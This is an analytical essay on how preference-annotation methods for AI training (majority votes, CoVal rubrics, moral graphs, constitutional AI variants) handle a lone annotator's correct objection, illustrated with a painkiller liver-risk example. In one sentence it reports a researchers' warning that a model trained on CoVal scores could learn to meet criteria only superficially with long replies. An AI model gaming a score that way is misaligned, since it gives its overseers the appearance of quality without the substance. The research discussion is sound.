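The complaint about tone is relevant, but it is a difference of taste, and the second half of the threshold does little to test those. The adjudicator can answer it in one sentence by noting that most annotators preferred A's tone, since the count is a good reason when the disagreement is about taste.

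Citing the count doesn't answer the liver objection, because the seven may not have known about the risk. The adjudicator has to check whether A contains the warning, and ask a pharmacist or consult a reliable reference about the danger. If the objection is correct, the adjudicator changes the label to B. If A does give the warning in its last line, the adjudicator quotes it and keeps the original label. Like the judges in *Portland Cement*, the reviewer doesn't need to be an expert in the subject to notice when a reply to the objection discusses only friendliness.

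The result still depends on what the dissenter writes. If she writes only that B is "more thorough", a strict adjudicator could dismiss her objection as too vague, as the Sixth Circuit did with the Conservancy's letter. In annotation, though, the adjudicator can ask her what A left out. If none of the nine annotators notices the risk, there is no objection to answer.

The procedure guarantees less for the joke about a religious group. The two objectors say that it demeans people like them. That claim is relevant and would change the label if true, so the adjudicator must explain why she accepts or rejects it. But a reviewer who checks only for a reasoned answer could approve a careful explanation for either decision. Agency officials may also start with strong opinions, and Levin doubts that courts should pressure them to change a rule merely to show an open mind. The objectors would get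 a reply they could dispute, but they might still lose to an adjudicator who sees the joke differently.

### Where the comparison fails

Annotators work for the developer or its contractor, whereas people who comment on regulations speak for themselves, and the agency can't dismiss them for objecting. NVIDIA's vendor dropped annotators who often disagreed with the others, and anyone who knows about such a policy has a reason to keep quiet. A procedure for answering annotators' objections would need to protect people who turn out to be wrong as well as those who are right, since they can't always tell in advance whether they are right.

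Developers also lack an agency's public authority. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that companies write their own policies for how AI systems should behave, often with little public input or scrutiny. Laws ideally come from processes the public can see and hold to account. Answering objections with good reasons doesn't give a company the right to decide a moral dispute for millions of users.

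OpenAI has sought public input on its guidelines. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to propose principles for a model and vote on them. Participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the principles that won enough agreement within each group of like-minded participants. This gives minority groups some protection, but it still selects principles by support, so it is closer to counting than to an agency's duty to answer objections.

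Weinberg suspects that some officials care about ordinary citizens' comments only because a judge could overturn the rule if the agency responds poorly. Treasury gave a stock answer despite that risk. No court reviews how a developer answers its annotators, so a developer has less reason to do better, and an employee who reviews a colleague's answers may hesitate to send them back.

The largest difference is that a comment addresses a general rule, while a label settles one case. He and colleagues compare writing principles for an AI system to making law, and judging particular answers by those principles to deciding court cases. On that view, notice and comment suits writing guidelines better than labeling answers. The liver objection could lead to a new instruction that replies about this painkiller must mention the risk whenever the user has been drinking, which annotators could then apply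 to every similar conversation.

He and colleagues tested a related idea by rewriting ambiguous rules and checking them on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The rewritten rules made a panel of interpreters more consistent, which is useful, but a panel can also agree on how to apply a bad rule. One written answer about alcohol and painkillers could correct hundreds of labels without hundreds of separate disputes, but if the adjudicator got the medicine wrong, the same answer would make all those labels wrong.

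## How annotators' reasons can be built into training

Only one of the nine annotators could have suggested the rule about alcohol and painkillers. Several research teams have tried to turn annotators' reasons into written rules or scores that can guide a model. In some of their methods, researchers don't ask annotators for reasons, and in most, annotators never see each other's reasons. All of the methods still use counting at some step, and what happens to a lone objection depends largely on which step that is.

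### Criteria written by participants

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenAI dataset whose rankings Holliday and colleagues used to test Nash learning. The dataset also records what people wanted from each answer. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and numbers further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Together, the criteria for a prompt form a rubric, a written list for scoring answers to it.

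OpenAI used language models to remove entries that weren't criteria (such as "+1") and criteria that were too subjective, self-contradictory, unclear or irrelevant. This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. This stage might have removed a criterion as vague as "be more thorough", even if its author had something specific in mind.

The rubrics come in two versions. The full version keeps every criterion left after cleaning, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context.

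To make the core version, a language model and human reviewers reworded the criteria so that meeting each one counts in an answer's favour. They merged criteria with the same meaning, then kept up to four compatible ones per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings. The core rubric for the Senegal question includes neither of the criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

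### How a CoVal score adds up

In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds to its score:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest achievable score for that prompt. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria rated by more people, but the weight grows slowly. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater, and it would need 10,000 raters to count ten times as much.

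Suppose 16 people rate "be friendly" for the painkiller prompt, and their average rating is 4. This criterion contributes 4 × 2 = 8. One participant writes "warn about the risk to the liver" and rates it 9, so it contributes 9 × 1 = 9. If reply A meets only the first criterion and reply B only the second, B wins. Adding up all the ratings instead would have put A ahead by 64 to 9.

So a lone objector can win under the full version, which no rule based on the ballots alone would allow. But her criterion wins because she feels strongly about it, and the rule would treat a mistaken warning the same way. If she had rated it 7, A would have won. A would also have won if somebody else had written "greet the user warmly" and rated it 5, because the full version doesn't merge overlapping criteria.

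Participants did not see the criteria that others wrote themselves, so they had no chance to learn about the liver risk or point out that a warning was wrong.

The core version scores an answer by the share of criteria it satisfies. The liver warning could be among the top four criteria, since selection depends on average ratings and its only rating is a 9. It would then count as much as friendliness, and the two replies would tie.

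### Testing CoVal against people's rankings

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants. For each prompt, participants ranked the crowd's original favorite answer, a rewrite that incorporated criteria from the full rubric, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

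The answer with the higher CoVal score won just over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Larger gaps between scores predicted the winner more reliably. The scores matched a single combined ranking for each prompt more often, putting pairs of answers in the same order 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the core version. This is partly because participants disagree with one another, so no score could match all of them individually.

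On the four original answers, the corresponding figures were only 61% and 58%, although the participants had written their criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. The result may have been better on the new answers because two of the three were improved versions of the third, and people may have liked the improvements for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

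The combined ranking averages each answer's position across participants, which produces the same order as a Borda count, so the test measures how well the criteria reproduce a vote. If most participants had overlooked the liver risk, a rubric that included it would have done worse on this test than one that left it out.

CoVal's clearest advantage is that people can see and dispute what goes into a score. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. One of the criteria GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, which some people may think a chatbot shouldn't urge on anyone. If they delete that criterion, GPT-5-Thinking still scores higher, meeting all three remaining criteria while GPT-5-Chat meets two. A conventional reward model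 gives only a number, so people can't remove a criterion they disagree with.

OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a tool for research and for diagnosing model behaviour. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise the score could learn to write long replies that meet the criteria only superficially.

### How justifications changed OpenAI's rules

OpenAI had already used feedback from the same study to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants wrote justifications for their rankings, in their native language if they wished. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy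 theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, a reasoning model read the rankings and justifications, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. One person's justification could prompt a suggestion, but the model kept it only if it improved the match with the group's rankings.

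In the other method, a researcher read the feedback and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' justifications supported each change, opposed it or didn't address it. This method takes more human work, but it caught things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, it showed that participants would want the model to take account of an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

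Recording "no comment" separately from disagreement could help a lone objector. In a vote count, the seven annotators who preferred reply A count against the reply with the warning, but their written justifications might show that none of them criticized the warning itself.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group for manipulation. The new text clarified that this covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a particular politician or party.

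Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI set this aside because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had previously said it intended to allow this, but it deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two decisions and notes that participants may not have fully considered safety while ranking answers.

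On political targeting, OpenAI gave a reason more weight than the number of participants on each side. The decision is easy to defend, because participants judged one reply at a time, and a persuasive message to one voter looks much less dangerous than a million different messages to a million voters. But the reason came from OpenAI rather than the participants, and OpenAI's staff also approve the final text, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

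A participant's unusual objection was less likely to have an effect, because OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements among participants for future research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The exercise was therefore better suited to finding where the Spec differed from common opinion than where common opinion was wrong.

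### Asking which value is wiser

Participants in the OpenAI study never had to consider one another's reasons. The moral graph, a method from the Meaning Alignment Institute, requires them to. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set it out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

A chatbot first interviews each participant about what matters in answering a particular prompt, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and records the result on a "values card". The researchers define a value as something people consider when choosing that matters to them beyond the practical needs of the choice. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open and wants to be able to talk intimately there, but only the second consideration is a value. On the abortion prompt, one participant valued helping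 the girl make her own choice without pushing any other agenda, and another valued helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

Participants then judge which value in each pair is wiser in that context. If a majority of those asked consider one wiser, the graph gains a link to it from the other value, and the link records the context. The values that people most often judge wiser rank highest, and the researchers hope that developers will eventually train models to follow them.

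The method still uses a majority vote, but participants vote on whether one value is wiser than another. After reading somebody else's value, they can acknowledge that it is wiser than the one they began with. This is close to Manin's idea that people form their preferences partly by listening to others, although participants only read each other's values and don't discuss them.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive prompts. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. About 70% learned about other people's values, and 75% gained respect for them. The values ranked wisest often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion.

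The system produced that last result without being told who the experts were. A developer using jury learning has to decide in advance how many seats to give women who have sought such advice, whereas in the moral graph these women could persuade other participants that their values were wiser. But this only helps a minority when the majority recognises its insight, and people may recognise it less readily in a group they dislike. High satisfaction also doesn't show that the winning values were right. The researchers left training a model for future work, so the results concern only the graph.

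The method suits the example of the joke about a religious group better than the painkiller example. One of the two objectors could describe what she thinks a comedian owes to the people in the joke, and some of the seven might agree that her value is wiser than theirs. The annotator who spotted the liver risk probably shares the other annotators' values and differs only in what she knows about the drug.

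### Guessing reasons from choices

Collecting reasons is slow, and most existing datasets contain only choices. Inverse constitutional AI tries to work backwards from those choices to the principles behind them. A constitution, in this context, is a list of principles in plain language that a developer can use to guide or train a model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes five steps:

1. A language model looks at preference comparisons and suggests principles that might explain them.
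2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It picks one principle from each group.
4. A language model tests how well each principle helps to reproduce the original choices.
5. The principles that do best become the constitution.

The aim is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match.

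This objective uses reasons to predict choices. If the dataset contains only the majority label for the painkiller prompt, the language model will generate reasons to prefer A, such as "be friendly". If the dataset keeps all nine votes, the model's explanation of a vote for B may mention the missing warning. But a principle that requires the warning predicts B, so it matches only two of the nine votes on this prompt. It could still be included if it predicts choices on other prompts, but not if most annotators overlook drug interactions there too.

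A debate can produce a wider range of reasons. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a language model argue about each comparison in the voices of several personas. The system then derives its principles from the competing rationales. On two datasets of preferences about creative work, this method predicted choices better on average than asking a model to deliberate or earlier ways of extracting principles. Language models acting as annotators also preferred the resulting constitutions.

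Despite the name, nobody who made the original choices takes part in the debate. One possible benefit is that a well-informed model might raise the liver risk even if all nine annotators had missed it. But Kingslin and colleagues still judge the principles largely by how well they predict the choices people made, so the objection about the liver risk would face the same test as before. Better prediction also doesn't show that the rationales are the ones people had in mind, since different reasons can lead to the same choice.

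### Why a list of principles doesn't settle a dispute

Suppose a constitution requires a model to be friendly, be brief and warn about health risks. Reply A to the painkiller question is friendlier and shorter, and reply B has the warning. If each principle gets one vote, A wins 2–1. If health comes first, B wins. Combining principles therefore raises the same aggregation problem as combining people's votes.

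Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the way principles are applied matters. They extracted principles from three preference datasets using six sets of language models, then applied the same principles in different ways. One method took a majority vote among the principles, and another had a language model read the whole list and decide. These two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%.

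Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had failed. The two methods then agreed on 78% of decisions and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% and 64.6%. The other 22% of decisions still depended on how the principles were combined.

The wording of a principle also doesn't fix its meaning. When two language models both judged that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. A developer could publish a constitution that includes the liver warning and still get reply A, because the model applying it gives more weight to friendliness. Listing the reasons makes them visible, but someone also has to specify which take priority.

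### Training on the reasons annotators wrote

Some datasets already contain annotators' own explanations, so there is no need to guess their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA dataset described earlier. A user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to put the concern in English. A longer reply, which the annotator preferred, asks what the two strange words mean. She wrote that the first reply seemed dismissive and the second was more open to a playful prompt. Without her explanation, a language model might guess that she liked the extra detail.

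Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to turn such explanations into general principles. It groups similar principles, summarises the five closest to the centre of each group, and scores the results by how well they predict annotators' choices. The formula is

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The added 9 lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A rule about tone that is relevant to 1,000 comparisons and right about 600 of them scores 59%, while a rule about mixing alcohol and medicine that is relevant to five comparisons and right about all of them scores only 36%. The second rule would have to be right about 14 out of 14 comparisons to overtake the first. And if most annotators missed the danger, the rule would count as wrong whenever it identified the safer reply.

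Bell and colleagues recognise that rare but serious risks will get too little attention in this kind of data. Safety-related words appeared in only 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 explanations, compared with 10.7% of responses to PRISM, a survey that asked people in general terms how AI should behave. The researchers therefore took half of their ten principles from the explanations and half from PRISM. For the PRISM half, they used a grouping method designed to represent different sets of values fairly, in which each group should stand for at least three statements.

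Researchers compared a new constitution, which drew on both annotators' explanations and principles from PRISM, with one that inverse constitutional AI had inferred from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Every response that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, but PRISM was the richer source of all three themes, so the survey can't show how much the explanations contributed. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the two sets did about equally well, except that the principles inferred from choices alone scored higher for fairness.

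Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The version trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its replies, compared with 37% for the other. The two did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The results are encouraging evidence that a constitution's content affects how a model behaves, but the PRISM principles may again explain much of the difference, and the researchers labelled the replies themselves.

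A developer could skip the constitution and train a reward model on the explanations directly. For each comparison, the reward model would learn to write the annotator's explanation and then make her choice. Its loss could be

−log P(explanation) − log P(choice, given the explanation)

with both probabilities also depending on the prompt and the two answers. HelpSteer3-Preference and Community Alignment already contain suitable explanations. An advantage of this approach is that a reason can carry over from one prompt to another. If annotators elsewhere had explained that a reply omitted a drug interaction, the reward model might recognise the same fault in the painkiller reply.

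Counting would still affect what the reward model learned. An ideal reward model trained on all nine painkiller explanations would mention the liver about one time in nine. A developer who drew nine explanations from it would have about a 65% chance of seeing that objection at least once. If the developer then took the most common choice, it would probably be reply A. If the developer instead searched the nine explanations for serious objections, they could find the danger using the same reward model.

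### What happens to the liver warning

The table compares how the main methods would probably treat one annotator's warning when most of the others don't know about the risk.

| Method | Source of the reasons | Where counting returns | The liver warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal, full version | Participants' criteria | Criteria with more raters get more weight | Can win if its author rates it highly |
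| CoVal, core version | Participants' criteria, merged | The highest average ratings are kept | May survive, then counts the same as friendliness |
| Collective alignment | Participants' justifications | Automated changes must fit the crowd's rankings | Probably lost unless a researcher notices it |
| Moral graph | Interviews about values | A majority must judge a value wiser | Others might see it, but it is a fact more than a value |
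| Inverse constitutional AI | A language model's guesses | Principles must predict choices | Probably never suggested, or scored low |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Annotators' explanations | Principles must predict choices | Suggested, then scored low |

None of these methods includes a step for looking up whether the painkiller endangers the liver. Several judge correctness by the crowd's choices, so a correct objection that most people missed looks like an error.

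Adding such a step to CoVal wouldn't take much work. Participants wrote roughly 9,000 of its 15,000 or so criteria, if the cleaning left the ready-made ones in place. At the rates assumed earlier for disputed labels, screening and checking those 9,000 would take about 300 hours. The checkers would also have to consider whether the criteria participants wrote reliably reflect what they noticed.

Having participants rate each other's criteria might be simpler, but the result could depend on whether they see the evidence behind those criteria. In the painkiller case, if the other eight annotators learned that the danger was real and rated the warning 8, its average rating would be about 8.1 and its contribution under CoVal's rule would rise from 9 to 14. If they saw the warning without evidence and rated it 1 because it seemed fussy, its contribution would fall to about 3.

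The objection to the joke would probably fare worse. Suppose one of the two objectors writes that a reply shouldn't make her religious group the butt of a joke, and rates this criterion 9. It contributes 9 as long as nobody else can see it. If the others can rate it too, and the second objector gives it 9 but the remaining seven annotators give it −2, the average drops to 0.44 and the contribution to less than 1. Letting others rate a criterion may help its author persuade them, but it also lets them outvote her.

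## What an annotator's judgement is for

Whether a seven-to-one majority among annotators matters depends on what the developer wanted their judgements for. A developer who wants to know if a drug is dangerous doesn't need a vote once a pharmacist has looked it up. But if the developer has promised the public a say, it can't discard the result because the losing side argued better. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, and much of the dispute over whether to count votes or weigh reasons comes from people assuming different roles.

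### Extension, evidence and authority

Under what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who know what they want but can't look at every answer. If the designers disagree with a label, they can simply change it.

Under the evidence model, annotators tell designers something they didn't know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's view, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. Ignoring good evidence is irrational, but a designer may reject evidence that turns out to be bad.

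Under the authority model, annotators' judgements are decisions, which give the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are mistaken, much as a law binds people who would have voted against it. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator could have this authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

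A question's wording can suggest which role annotators should take. "Which best fits company policy?" asks them to think like the designers, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about other people. The table gives Coyne's advice for each role, and its last column follows from his account.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check them | How to combine answers | What a sound objection does |
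|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | One label is usually enough | Raises a question for the designers |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether they agree | One label is usually enough | Can defeat any number of votes |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of those views | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages | Adds one view, unless it shows that votes were misinformed |
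| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair, often majority rule | May persuade voters, but doesn't cancel their votes |

Checking for agreement can do harm when it is used for the wrong purpose. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television so that their coders would agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

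### Why an objection can defeat any number of votes

The earlier calculation for the jury theorem treated each vote for A as evidence that A is better. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

P(vote for A, if A is safe) / P(vote for A, if A is dangerous)

A ratio above 1 raises the odds that A is safe. But someone who has never heard that the painkiller can harm a drinker's liver will vote the same way whether or not it can, so her ratio is 1. Seven such votes, or seven hundred, leave the odds unchanged. The majority's votes therefore carried no information about safety, and the liver objection doesn't have to outweigh them.

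This depends on what the seven knew. If they were pharmacists who had considered the risk and judged it negligible at that dose, their votes would be strong evidence against the objection. The developer therefore has to find out why people voted as they did and whether the dissenter's claim is true.

Reasons matter less when annotators are used as evidence of a community's views. An eloquent case against the joke about a religious group doesn't change how many people find it acceptable, but it can show that some votes are poor evidence, for instance by pointing out an allusion in the punchline that several annotators missed. The vote count is often poor evidence too. If the nine annotators were a random sample, a 7–2 vote would give a standard 95% interval of about 45% to 94% for the share of the population that approves. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*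 (2021) estimates that capturing a population's range of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and cites a project that used 641 people to label 15 examples.

If annotators have authority, the side with the better argument can still lose the vote. It can ask for another vote, and has a strong case for one if the first rested on a factual mistake. Coyne also thinks annotators' discretion may be limited, so that a ruling on what counts as harmful must at least reflect a reasonable view of harm. Deliberative democrats such as Cohen would go further, because they think a vote has authority only if the group has dealt with the objections.

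Under the extension model, an objection is a sign that the designers may have overlooked something. OpenAI's researchers answered questions from InstructGPT's annotators about difficult cases in a shared chat room. An annotator could have asked there whether a friendly tone should outweigh a missing warning, and the researchers' reply would have settled the question regardless of how the other eight had voted.

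The two main arguments for majority rule therefore assume different roles for annotators. Condorcet's theorem requires a right answer for annotators to find, so it fits the evidence model. May's theorem requires that voters have an equal say, which is natural for people with authority but odd for witnesses, since some know more than others. Nine contractors whom a vendor picked for agreeing with one another don't represent the public, so a developer can't defend their majority label as a democratic decision.

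### Projects that combine incompatible roles

An annotator's judgement can sometimes serve more than one purpose. Coyne uses an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks we should comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Designers may also want annotators to track the facts or the community's standards, in which case extending the designers' judgement means gathering evidence. But annotators can't represent the public independently if the developer removes them for disagreeing with it.

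InstructGPT mostly followed the extension model, and its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. Yet they also asked applicants to assess their own ability to identify sensitive speech about different groups, which treats annotators as a source of knowledge the researchers lack. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant leaned towards this second view. Its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to draw on the wisdom of the crowd, but kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which could spread the researchers' opinions to the workers. Coyne accepts that this may have been a practical necessity. These inconsistencies are fairly minor, and he leaves open how many faults in trained models come from mixing approaches in this way.

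Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might have judged by company policy, another by her own conscience and a third by what she thought the public wanted, and the reward model would have learned from all three as if they had answered the same question.

Coyne worries most about developers who misdescribe what they do. A company could say that the public or independent experts decided how its chatbot behaves, while choosing annotators who share its opinions. It would keep nearly all the control but appear to have passed on responsibility for any harm.

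### The painkiller, the joke and the tone

Coyne assigns questions about medication dosage to the evidence model, and the liver warning belongs there too. Designers have no special knowledge of painkillers, so they should recruit people who do and check what those people tell them. Giving annotators authority over a medical fact would make no sense, because their votes don't change the risk to a user's liver.

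For tone, he favours the extension model, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and he sees no moral need for it to consult anyone else. The seven votes for the friendly reply are then useful market research, which the company can ignore if it wants a drier house style.

The joke is harder to classify. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so the developer should estimate what share of people object. But he doesn't say which community should set the standard for a joke about one religious group, and communities differ. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues found that users of the forum Reddit prefer informality and jokes, whereas annotators for two widely used preference datasets dislike them. They also found that users of LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots,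 tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Those votes are good evidence of what the users like, but they give a developer little reason to produce toxic content unless the users also have some authority over the chatbot.

Members of the religious group might reject the whole approach. The two earlier arguments for giving their votes extra weight give them different roles. One is that experience makes them better judges of whether the joke demeans them, which would make them witnesses to a fact. The other is that they should have the authority to decide because they bear the consequences. Majority rule is easier to defend to people who sometimes win, but members of a small religion may lose every vote on jokes about religion.

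### What annotators disagree about

How much the evidence model for facts matters depends on how often annotators disagree about facts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted disputed comparisons from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets by cause. A dispute can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
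| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

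Most of these disputes resemble the one over tone. A lone dissenter is most likely to be right in the disputes in the last row, because they concern mistakes in the chatbot's answers that some annotators missed or took less seriously. At the rates of disagreement reported earlier, either dataset would have between 5,000 and 6,000 such disputes per 100,000 comparisons. The categories are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers agreed only moderately about why annotators had disagreed, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

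In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained a different breakdown using conversations from Anthropic's dataset. Annotators disagreed most often (37% of cases) because they had different thresholds, such as how helpful an answer must be to count as helpful. In another 29% of cases they used different criteria, and 28% involved subjective requests, such as what to see in San Diego. Labelling mistakes accounted for 2%, and misinformation or irrelevance in both answers for 4%. This suggests that factual objections caused a smaller share of disagreements than Zhang and colleagues found, though the categories don't match closely.

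Some votes may not express a view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Annotators may likewise produce a rating because the task requires one. In the paper's tests, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much labels can depend on shaky judgements, but not that the new verdicts were better. Checking for consistency doesn't exclude a dissenter who is sure of her view, as filtering for agreement with others would. But a consistency check can't detect shared ignorance, since people who have never heard of the liver risk will overlook it every time.

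### When several answers are acceptable

Preference comparisons can also make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both dates are defensible, but choosing a single winning label would discard one of them.

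The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three answers to each prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not and explained why, rather than picking a favourite. They accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, and on 79% of prompts at least two answers had majority support. A majority accepted the answer in third position on 73 prompts, but it would have been the single winner on only 14.

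The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study therefore gives good evidence that people often accept several answers, but little that they agree about which ones. The written explanations help somewhat, because they show that at least some participants had sensible grounds for accepting an answer that didn't win.

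A developer could ask annotators whether each reply is acceptable, much as Resnick asks whether anybody can't live with an option. In the painkiller case, this would separate the two dissenters, since probably only the one who noticed the liver risk would reject A. If everyone finds both tones acceptable, the developer can use either. The rejections of the painkiller reply and the joke would remain, and those are worth examining.

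The option to reject both answers is useful too. Yeh and colleagues describe a user who asks for advice on robbing a neighbour's house and gets two answers that both help. Annotators who must choose one can only pick arbitrarily, and the reward model then learns that one harmful answer is better than the other.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

It is tempting to conclude that developers should preserve disagreement about values and average it away on factual questions. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that this is a mistake, because disagreement can help people find the truth. They give four reasons:

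- People with different backgrounds know different things, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.
- People who have faced a form of oppression and thought it through with others may recognise harms that outsiders miss.
- Someone who expects a challenge has a motive to look for better evidence and to examine the other side's case.
- Disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to be less confident.

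Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diversity to help most when a task is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge that few people have. Even medical experts labelling clinical data can disagree in informative ways. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the liver warning, an evaluator notices a privacy risk that her colleagues miss, because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the chatbot's output. A majority vote would treat her as an outlier. They would therefore ask annotators for justifications along with labels.

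They don't want to protect every minority opinion. They also don't think that belonging to a group is enough to give someone special insight into how it is treated. That insight takes critical reflection with other people, and outsiders can sometimes join in. For the joke, this suggests consulting community organisations that have dealt with religious abuse, rather than just adding annotators of the relevant religion.

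They base their case on philosophy and research on groups, and don't test it on preference data. They also deliberately leave aside political reasons for including people, so their case supports keeping disagreement as evidence but doesn't establish who should have the final word.

### Splitting the task

A critic can object that most real annotation involves all three roles at once. The question "Which reply is better?" covers medicine, manners and company style together, and the seven votes for A don't show which of these the annotators were judging. Coyne agrees, and would divide the task. Pharmacists could judge whether the reply is safe, a sample of the community could judge whether it is offensive, and annotators trained in the company's style could judge the tone. Each group would have its own instructions, checks and aggregation rule.

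*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) supports the diagnosis but raises a doubt about the remedy. Factual errors had relatively little effect on annotators' overall scores, so a single score can easily hide them. But when annotators rated each type of error separately, they also wrongly marked some answers down for factual errors and contradictions. The researchers suspect that a first impression of the whole answer influenced each rating. Clearer instructions and trained annotators could reduce this effect. Coyne's specialists might be less prone to it, though a friendly reply can sway them too.

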